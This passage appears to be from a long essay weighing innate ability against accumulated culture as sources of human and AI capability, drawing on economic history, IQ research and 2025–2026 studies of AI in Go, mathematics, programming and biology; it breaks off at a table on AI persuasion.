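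British output per person somewhat more than doubled between 1800 and 1900, and the population more than tripled, so total output grew seven- or eightfold. If a genetic change of 0.1 standard deviations in ability caused the doubling in output per person, then a change of one standard deviation would double it ten times, making people about 1,000 times as rich. No known relationship between ability and income is nearly that strong.

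The longer history is no kinder to the idea of a steady effect:

| Period | Upper-range genetic change, standard deviations | English productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 to 1600 | 0.30 | About zero |
| 1600 to 1800 | 0.20 | About 50 per cent |
| 1810 to 1860 | 0.05 | About 28 per cent, or more than 100 per cent if coal's effect on the need for land counts as productivity |

If selection ran at a constant rate, most of the genetic change happened before growth began, and productivity rose fastest when there was the least time for further change.

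A better argument for the genetic view is that a small rise in the average greatly increases the share of exceptional people. If the average rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the share of people at least three standard deviations above the old average rises from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 160. England could therefore have had more than four times as many potential Newcomens per head in 1800 as in 1300. This is the most favourable reading of Clark's theory, and it fits the French evidence on the importance of a well-informed few. For the nineteenth century, however, the same calculation gives an increase of only about 40 per cent in the share of such people, while population growth alone more than tripled their number.

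In Galor and Moav's model, a small genetic change could have come before a large jump in output, because selection only had to bring the population to the point where education and technology began to reinforce each other. The long delay after 1300 would then be expected. But this makes the theory much harder to test within England, because it no longer predicts that output and genes will change together, so countries that industrialised later are more informative.

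### Japan and the two Koreas

For more than two centuries, Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out. American warships forced them to open the country's ports in the 1850s, and in 1868 a new government took power that was determined to catch up with Europe and the United States. It hired foreign engineers, sent students and officials abroad, and in 1872 opened its first railway and announced a national system of elementary schools. Output per person nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia, one of Europe's great powers.

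That victory came only 37 years, or about one and a half generations, after the new government took power. At the rate in the example above, natural selection could have raised average ability by less than 0.04 standard deviations in that time. Japan's leaders had gained access to knowledge that Europeans had taken centuries to build up, and the Japanese people already had the ability to learn and use it.

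People needed technical knowledge in a language they could read, and contact alone did not provide it. Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein found that technical writing in the late nineteenth century was scarce in most languages outside western Europe. The Japanese government sponsored a huge translation effort and compiled technical dictionaries. Japan's exports shifted towards the industries that could benefit most from British patents only after about as much technical knowledge was available in Japanese as had been available in German in 1870. The cultural view predicts this delay, which came from the time it took to make the knowledge readable.

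Clark's answer to the Japanese case is that he thinks richer people also left more descendants in Japan before 1868, though their advantage was smaller than in England, so Japan may have been partly prepared for industrialisation. Galor and Moav could add that copying an industrial economy is easier than starting the first one. Japan also had widespread schooling, busy markets and excellent craftsmen before 1868, which are advantages on the cultural view too. The speed of Japan's rise therefore rules out the idea that new genes had to spread during industrialisation, but earlier selection could still have made that rise possible.

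Korea is a better test, because its two halves had shared the same rulers for centuries, first under a single kingdom and then under Japan, until the Soviet Union and the United States divided the country in 1945. The north had most of the heavy industry at the time. Famine killed hundreds of thousands of people there in the 1990s, and South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person is now roughly 30 times as high in the south.

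Three generations of selection at the upper-range rate would change the average by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Migration could have made a small difference at the start, since many landowners and educated families fled south. But even if a tenth of northerners had left and had been half a standard deviation more able than the rest of the population, the average among those who stayed would have fallen by less than 0.06 standard deviations. Neither effect could explain a thirtyfold gap in income.

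A threshold in innate ability can't explain the gap either. The contrast also counts against the simple cultural view that power depends only on the stock of knowledge. North Korea has universal schooling and trained engineers, who have had access to much of the world's technical literature. But its government restricts trade, travel and private business, which limits how much people can use what they know and learn from others.

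However, income is an incomplete measure of power. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and keeps a very large army, so a poor country of about 26 million people can deter much richer ones. Its leaders gained this power over others by concentrating knowledge and resources on one purpose, but most North Koreans have far less power to live as they wish than South Koreans do.

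## Rising test scores and exceptional individuals in modern societies

During the twentieth century, psychologists gave intelligence tests to millions of people, so researchers no longer have to guess at ability from skulls, tools or old DNA. Average scores rose from one generation to the next. The tests also let researchers compare people who grew up with the same schools, books and machines, and those comparisons provide the best evidence that innate intelligence matters.

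### The Flynn effect

In the 1980s James Flynn documented that average IQ scores were rising, first in the United States and then in other countries. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses put the rise at about three points per decade. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that American children of 1932 would have averaged about 80 by 1997 standards, and that nearly a quarter of them would have counted as "deficient".

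Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from nearly four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. The gains differed by type of ability:

| Type of ability | Example of a task | Gain, IQ points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Completing an unfamiliar pattern | 0.41 |
| Spatial | Turning a shape in one's mind | 0.30 |
| Full-scale | A whole test with many parts | 0.28 |
| Crystallised | Vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.21 |

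Fluid ability rose most, which is surprising because pattern puzzles seem to depend less on schooling than vocabulary does. Flynn thought that people had learned new habits of mind. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the correct answer on the test is that both are mammals. Schools and modern jobs trained people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about imaginary cases. If Flynn was right, much of the rise was itself cultural evolution.

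Natural selection could not have raised test scores this fast. The generous calculation for England gave a gain of 0.025 standard deviations, or about 0.4 IQ points, per generation. A rise of three points per decade is about 7.5 points per generation, roughly 20 times as much.

People's general ability also seems unlikely to have risen as much as their scores. A gain of 0.28 points a year adds up to 28 points in a century. If all of it were general ability, about 1 person in 8 would now be as able as the top 1 in 740 a century ago, and there is little sign of so many exceptional people. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips had grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. This suggests that ability rose less than scores did, though researchers may be cleverer and the remaining problems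 harder.

### Falling scores in Norway

In several countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. *The secular trend* cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and another that found them in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas. Norway has unusually good records because it tested most young men before military service. Their average score rose among those born between 1962 and 1975 and fell among those born later.

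Some researchers suspected that scores were falling because less able parents had long been having more children, passing on their genes, and that better schools and health had hidden the effect until those improvements stopped. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea by comparing brothers. Younger full brothers do not, on average, inherit better or worse genes than older ones, because they have the same parents. If scores changed only because some kinds of family were having more children than others, scores should show no trend between brothers after allowing for birth order.

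They found that the rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared in comparisons between brothers. This counts against explanations based on immigration or on which parents have more children. New mutations, which are more common in the children of older fathers, do not explain the pattern either, because they would tend to lower younger brothers' scores throughout the period and could not have produced the rise before 1975.

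The result depends partly on statistical adjustments. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain that their simpler method found a much smaller decline within families than across them. The two trends matched only after they made three corrections:

- The brother of a top scorer usually scores closer to the average, whichever of them was born first.
- Later-born sons tend to score below their older brothers, and this gap can change over time.
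- Towards the end of the period, more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers.

All three corrections are reasonable. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also checked directly whether less able men were having more children, and found the opposite.

The Norwegian result may not hold everywhere, since American data suggest a different pattern. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* cites several papers in which the Flynn effect arose mainly between families. This pattern doesn't require a genetic explanation, because families also differ in income, education and how they raise children.

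The rise and fall in Norwegian test scores may not reflect changes in general ability. Norway's armed forces have used the same test since 1954, with sections on patterns, words and mathematics. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise up to 1993 came mainly from the patterns section and the later decline from words and mathematics. They attribute both changes to specific skills and to changes in how the test works, not to a change in the general ability that the sections share. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) suggests a related explanation for declines, that different abilities have become less strongly correlated, perhaps because people specialise more.

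*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites research that attributes the decline in Norwegian test scores to outdated vocabulary questions and people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. A man who is slow at mental arithmetic but carries a phone can calculate far more than his father could. If such tools did lower the scores, the same technology that made people more powerful also made them less able to calculate unaided.

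### How much schooling adds

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of how schooling affects test scores. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, they used 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found a gain of about one to five IQ points for each additional year. The size of the gain depended on the kind of study, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* describes:

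| Comparison | Gain per year of schooling, IQ points |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| People who had an additional year of basic education and people who did not | 2.06 |
| People with the same earlier score who then spent different amounts of time in higher education | 1.20 |

The first two comparisons are fairly trustworthy, because a birthday or a change in the law decides who gets more schooling. The third is weaker. Suppose two pupils both score 110 at the age of 15 and only one goes to university. Scores depend partly on luck, and the one who goes is more likely to have been unlucky on the day. That pupil will probably do better on a later test even if university adds nothing. *A formal model* concludes that allowing for this problem shrinks the estimated effect.

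Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with different areas making the change at different times between 1955 and 1972. This was a good natural experiment because researchers could compare young men who were similar except in how much schooling they had to complete. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites their estimate that IQ rose 3.7 points for each additional year of schooling, measured at about age 19 among more than 100,000 men.

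Schooling could therefore account for a large part of the Flynn effect. In the United States, average schooling rose by roughly six years during the twentieth century. At two IQ points per year of schooling, this would add 12 points, a little under half of the 28 points that Pietschnig and Voracek's figures imply for a century. The calculation is rough, because a year of school at age six may not have the same effect as a year at 17. Schooling may also improve particular skills rather than general ability, as Ritchie and two colleagues found in 2015 among Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70.

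Learned skills seem to help economies grow. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that between 1960 and 2000, countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher on international mathematics and science tests grew about two percentage points a year faster. The cultural view predicts a connection like this, since pupils learn mathematics and science from other people. But growth also pays for schools, so it is hard to tell from the twentieth century, when test scores and technological power rose together, which one caused the other.

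### Genes and growth in Iceland

While test scores were rising across much of the world, genetic variants associated with more education were becoming slightly less common in Iceland. Kong, Frigge and colleagues calculated polygenic scores for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 (*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, 2017). They estimate that the average polygenic score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

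People with higher scores had fewer children, mainly because they started later. Women who scored one standard deviation higher had their first child about seven months later and had 0.08 fewer children on average. The link disappears if one ignores children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger. The link remained strong among people with the same amount of education, so the tendency of students to postpone having children does not fully explain it.

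People with higher scores tend to live longer, so the oldest people who survived to give a sample had unusually high scores for their generation. The researchers had to correct for this bias. Across everyone in the study, scores appeared to fall by 0.018 standard deviations per decade. Among people born since 1940, few of whom had died, the decline was 0.012. A separate calculation, based on how many children people had and when, gave 0.010.

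Kong and colleagues also converted the decline into IQ points. Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with an IQ 3.8 points higher. The score explained only 3.74 per cent of the differences in education, while all relevant genes together might explain about 30 per cent. If the unmeasured genes behave like the measured ones, the effect on IQ is about eight times as large as the effect calculated from the score alone.

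| Cause of change | IQ points per decade | IQ points over eight decades |
|---|---|---|
| Genes captured by the polygenic score | −0.038 | −0.3 |
| All relevant genes, by extrapolation | −0.30 | −2.4 |
| Flynn effect, from American tests between 1932 and 1978 | +3.0 | +24 |

Both genetic estimates are probably too high. Family studies by Tan and colleagues showed that more than half of the apparent effect of genetic scores on cognitive performance disappears when researchers compare siblings. The last row is also uncertain for Iceland, because Kong and colleagues had no local measurements of the Flynn effect and used the American figure.

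During those eight decades, Iceland changed from a poor country of farmers and fishermen into one of the richest in the world. Kari Stefansson, one of Kong's co-authors, noted in a statement quoted by ZME Science that education levels had also risen for decades despite the genetic trend. On the innate view, wealth and education should have declined. The genetic loss, perhaps a third of a point, is too small to show what a large genetic change would do, but Iceland's case does show that a country can industrialise quickly without any genetic improvement in ability.

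### Mathematical talent and later discoveries

Two pupils in the same classroom have access to much the same stock of knowledge, so if only one of them later makes discoveries, something other than access to knowledge must explain the difference. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied this in *Invisible Geniuses* by following the careers of all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this yearly contest, school students try to solve six difficult problems worth seven points each.

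Everyone in this group was exceptionally good at mathematics, but those who scored higher still tended to achieve more later. Each additional point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later success. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. That ratio is rather uncertain because only about nine participants had won a Fields Medal.

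The results for other fields are more mixed. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) studied 2,124 winners of major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the study. But former participants in any of the five main science Olympiads accounted for only 5 per cent of the winners. Of the prizes they won, 82 per cent went to participants in the Mathematical Olympiad, one went to a participant in the chemistry Olympiad, and none went to participants in the biology Olympiad. This may be because biologists depend more on laboratories and teams, although the biology Olympiad began only in 1990, so its participants have had less time to win prizes.

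The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth reached similar conclusions with a much larger share of the population. Since the early 1970s, it has used a college entrance exam to identify 12- and 13-year-olds in roughly the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 1,650 of them together had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. Those who had scored near the top of this group as children were more likely to have patents and scientific publications than those near the bottom. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that this remained true among people with the same level of degree. So, at least in science, there is no sign that additional ability stops helping once someone is clever enough to get a doctorate.

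These studies do not measure innate intelligence directly. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as problem-solving ability in the teenage years and do not try to estimate how much comes from practice. A high score may also help someone get into a better university. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain why some 12-year-olds can do mathematics meant for 17-year-olds, and researchers find substantial genetic influence on mathematical ability. The results make it very likely that innate differences affect who makes discoveries.

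The same Olympiad data also show how much opportunity matters. Participants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same score. Coming from a poor country was associated with as large a loss as scoring about 13 points lower, which is more than the standard deviation of 11 points. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why. Weaker universities and lack of money are likely causes, but people in poor countries may also prefer better-paid careers, or they may train harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would reflect less talent.

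### Swedish executives and top earners

People gain power by running large companies as well as by making scientific discoveries. Sweden once tested nearly all young men at about the age of 18, before military service, and Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) used the scores of more than a million of them to find out how able chief executives are. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114 or higher. On a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height, he was in the top 5 per cent.

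Executives are therefore cleverer than average, but many men who work under them are cleverer still. The researchers calculated that for every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of such a company. The AI researcher Katja Grace has likewise argued that the cleverest people are not especially powerful.

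Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) found a similar limit for earnings among about 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose with wages over most of the range, but levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the average once wages passed about €60,000 a year. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

Pay and position are imperfect measures of power, and a brilliant man who prefers mathematics to management will not appear among the top earners. But both studies fit the idea that power over others depends heavily on things besides intelligence, such as connections, ambition and luck. Chief executives get most of their power from the organisation they run, whereas a mathematician can sometimes produce something important alone.

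### Who makes a discovery and what others can do with it

In the third century BCE, Archimedes found the area enclosed by a parabola and a straight line with an ingenious proof. Today a school pupil can find it in a few lines using calculus, but that doesn't suggest the pupil is more intelligent than Archimedes. A discovery may require rare ability, but people who could never have made it can learn it from others.

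Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently within about ten years of each other, nearly 1,900 years after Archimedes died. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often at about the same time. Such coincidences make more sense if existing knowledge determines which discoveries are possible, and the most capable people working on a problem usually solve it first, than if progress depends only on when a genius happens to be born. But Newton and Leibniz were both extraordinary, and without such people calculus might have come much later.

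The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had enormous talent but, in his youth, few books and no expert teachers. G. H. Hardy, who later brought him to Cambridge, estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. It was remarkable for one person to repeat so much of what European mathematicians had done, but a student with access to a good library could have learned those results far more quickly.

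Kremer's model can distinguish inventing technology from using it, because inventiveness affects how fast technology grows, while output depends on its current level. Suppose two societies start with the same technology, but greater ability makes it grow by 2 per cent a year in one, compared with 1 per cent in the other. After ten years the abler society is only about 10 per cent ahead, but after 200 years its technology is about seven times as advanced. Even so, the less able society in year 200 is six times as advanced as the abler one was in year ten.

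Innate differences can therefore greatly affect the rate of progress while explaining little of the difference between one century and another. Studies of living people miss most of the effect of shared knowledge, because everyone in them can draw on the same discoveries. Historical comparisons show what accumulated knowledge can do, but they show little about the effect of innate ability, because no group in them is known to have been much more able than the others.

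### Ability far beyond the human range

The studies of young mathematicians are evidence against the idea that ability stops helping above some fairly low threshold, which is one reason to think that much greater ability would be useless. If differences within the top 1 per cent still affect who makes discoveries, a mind somewhat beyond the best living mathematician would probably discover more. The Swedish results suggest that its advantage might be smaller in business or politics, but they provide little evidence about minds outside the range that the researchers tested.

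IQ is not much use for thinking about a mind far more intelligent than any person's, because it measures a person's rank among other people. A person with an IQ of 130 is in about the top 2 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

Trends in the data can't simply be extended to minds far beyond human ones either. Each additional Olympiad point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications. Ten more points would mean 26 per cent more publications if these gains add up and about 30 per cent more if they compound, a difference too small to notice. But a thousand more points would mean 27 times as many publications if the gains add up and about 140 billion times as many if they compound. Data on people can't show which calculation is closer to the truth for such minds, and both may be badly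 wrong.

A much more capable mind might also differ from human minds in kind, as humans differ from chimpanzees in how well they learn from others. All the people in these studies have the same type of brain and learn at broadly similar speeds, so comparing them gives no information about what a different type of mind could do.

Some obstacles to discovery are outside the mind. An extremely able mathematician might finish in an afternoon a proof that would take others years. An equally able biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, although better judgement about which experiments to run could save years of work.

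## AI systems: gains in ability compared with gains in effect

AI systems learn differently from people, and their abilities have risen greatly within a few years, so they provide evidence that is unavailable from comparisons between people. Machines have no genes, so their closest equivalent to innate intelligence is the learning method that engineers build in before training begins. The best counterexample to the cultural view comes from the board game Go, where a good learning method was enough for a program to surpass centuries of human knowledge without inheriting any of it.

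### A program that learned Go by itself

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. People have played it for thousands of years, and experts pass on what they know through lessons, books and records of earlier games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then built AlphaGo Zero, which they described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They gave it the rules of Go but no human games or advice. It started by playing at random and improved by repeating four steps:

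1. A neural network takes in the position on the board and gives each possible move a probability. It also predicts the result as a number *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A search explores how the game might continue, using 1,600 simulations for each move. This usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
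4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those from the search and its prediction *v* is closer to *z*.

The prediction error is (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the network's prediction and *z* is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network predicts 0.8, the error is 0.04 if the player wins and 3.24 if the player loses. The adjusted network then guides a stronger search, which provides better examples for the next round of training.

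| Length of training | Games against itself | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| 40 days, with a larger network | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Master is the more informative comparison because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games and knowledge of Go.

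Silver and his colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, then came to choose variations that no professional had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn among their first lessons.

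So a learner can surpass the best humans without any access to human culture, at least in Go, but AlphaGo Zero needed a vast amount of experience to do it. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times that many in its first three days. It was more like an ordinary castaway who could try everything and start again after each death than a brilliant one who quickly works out how to live on an island. Its builders had also inherited decades of research on neural networks and the industry that made their chips.

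Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. Its rules are exact, so the program could practise on a perfect copy of the real task. Losing a game used only a little computing time, and the rules determined the winner as soon as each game ended.

The stranded explorers had none of these advantages, because a mistake about food could kill them and its effects might take weeks to appear. A simulation might have let them practise safely, but anyone able to build an accurate simulation of the Panamanian rainforest would already know most of what the explorers needed to learn.

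### What human players learned from Go programs

AlphaGo's victory also gave researchers a clear date from which to measure AI's effect on human play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare each move with the best one the program could find. The quality of players' decisions barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and similar programs became available.

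The players also became more original. Shin and colleagues found that games began to depart sooner from every earlier game in their records. On their index of quality, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar moves before 2016, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Professionals had done more than memorise the programs' choices. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's, and those moves improved too. Moves in the middle of the sequence the researchers studied also improved, even though by then nearly every game is unlike any before it.

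The timing makes AI the most likely cause, though there was no comparison group of professionals without access to it. The flat period before 2016 is harder to interpret because the analysis adjusts for who was playing, so it could miss progress that came from stronger newcomers replacing older players. If the best human play did stagnate, a large, well-connected community of experts had stopped improving while much better moves were still available. In the wheel experiments, people who inherited a theory mostly tested wheels that fitted it, and tradition may have restricted professional Go players in a similar way.

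AlphaGo Zero shows that culture is not always needed to gain ability. The ability gave the program no power, since it could only play Go. Human play changed because professionals could study the games and analysis of such programs, which is social learning in which people learn from a machine.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has some of the features that made Go easy for AI systems to learn. A failed proof harms nobody, and a computer can check a proof if someone writes out every step in a formal language such as Lean. But mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, and other experts can take months to check them.

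Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a maths test called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best AI systems could solve very few of these problems in mid-2025 and nearly all by September 2026. However, the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so a high score does not show that a system can discover something new.

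The First Proof challenge came closer to real research by asking for complete proofs of ten results that its creators had recently proved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the attempts were probably correct. OpenAI had also been confident about another, but experts found it to be wrong. OpenAI's researchers sometimes helped the model by prompting it to refine or clarify its reasoning.

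In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom co-wrote a paper verifying the proof. Bloom was an unlikely supporter, since in October 2025 he had documented how OpenAI claimed to have solved several of Erdős's problems when the solutions were already in the literature.

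Around the start of August, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and said that each advance solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The number of failures matters because ten successes in twelve attempts would be far more impressive than ten in a thousand. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude greatly improved on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

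In October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and find out whether the result is new.

### Inherited knowledge and new reasoning

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, all of these systems learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. Their results therefore combine inherited knowledge with whatever reasoning the systems add, in proportions that seem to vary. The solutions that OpenAI announced in October 2025 had already been published, so finding them took a good search and little or no new mathematics. It is less clear how much the systems added to the August results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the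 recent literature without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

Inherited knowledge can't fully explain the unit-distance result. Specialists had access to the same literature and had not found the argument, so the system must have used that knowledge in a way they had not. Its advantage may have come partly from having read more than any mathematician can. Axios reports that AI is beginning to find unexpected connections, which a very widely read mathematician might also do without being a deeper thinker than the specialists.

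Human mathematicians also depend on what they inherit, as Ramanujan's years of rediscovery showed, but they still contribute ideas of their own. The AI results support a combination of the two views. The systems needed existing mathematics to reach the frontier, and greater ability then let them go beyond it faster than people were doing. All the systems had learned some human mathematics, so the results don't show how far ability would get without it.

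A new theorem usually gives nobody any power until someone finds a use for it, which often takes decades. Cryptography is one exception, because someone who knows how to break a widely used code can immediately read private messages or forge signatures. Willison also mentions that Anthropic had used Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000. The effects on mathematicians themselves have been more personal. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes van Doorn, who works on Erdős's problems alongside a day job and decided in 2025 that he had to finish his projects soon if he wanted them to be his own.

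### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good place to compare ability with effect, because AI systems have become very good at it and companies keep detailed records. More than 70 per cent of developers reported using AI every day in 2026. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what developers say AI lets them do, one participant reported completing a year's project in two months. Another said they could do everything without AI, only more slowly. Such reports are weak evidence of how much faster people work, since earlier studies found that developers liked AI tools even when the tools had little measurable effect.

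*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data, from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's head of technology asked developers to use AI to double their output within a year, and he measured output by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

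| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request, lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review, per cent | 89 | 68 |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer, per cent | 39 | 21 |
| Pull requests with an AI review, per cent | 19 | 84 |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09 within ten months. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their more cautious estimate was a factor of 1.46. Other methods gave smaller gains, some too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but those methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice.

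Pull requests got bigger, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured the effect of the added code. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code and by only 12 per cent in parts from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

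Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Many reviewers began to approve changes without comment, and the company gave much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, though this measure doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed yet.

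A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, explains why speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose writing code takes half of the time needed to produce a piece of software, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI writes code ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast. If it writes code a thousand times as fast, the whole job becomes almost twice as fast, so the further hundredfold increase in coding speed adds only about 10 per cent to the overall speed.

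In 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that developers who used AI produced much more code, but the number of software releases rose far less. One possible explanation is that the slow steps come after the code is written, but developers may also be spending the time they save on improving software between releases.

Research on AI is a similar case, and an important one for Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work, but that there had been no sustained doubling in the rate of progress. These are the company's own assessments, and humans still supervised the work Claude led. The two findings are compatible because even if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would be only a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have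 to take over at least half of the work or speed up the remainder as well.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI systems do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, sometimes better than experts. To find out whether this ability helps people in a real laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI systems of the time.

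Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the series, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. Other results suggested that AI helped. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner.

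The obvious explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI system, which suggests that participants wanted to watch someone do the work. People learned to build boats and sew in much the same way long before they had writing.

But the results fit this explanation only partly. Growing cells was supposed to depend most on practical skill, yet more than half of the participants managed it even without AI. The systems were least helpful with a task that required analysing DNA sequences, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These errors reflect a lack of ability, not a difficulty in turning ability into effect, and newer systems may no longer make them. The trial shows that high scores on written tests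 in 2025 were a poor guide to what beginners could do with AI's help. It leaves open what experienced biologists could do with AI, and what beginners could do with the systems of late 2026.

### Persuasion and other direct influence

Greater ability has given AI systems influence most directly in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

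| Persuader | Average change in agreement, points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
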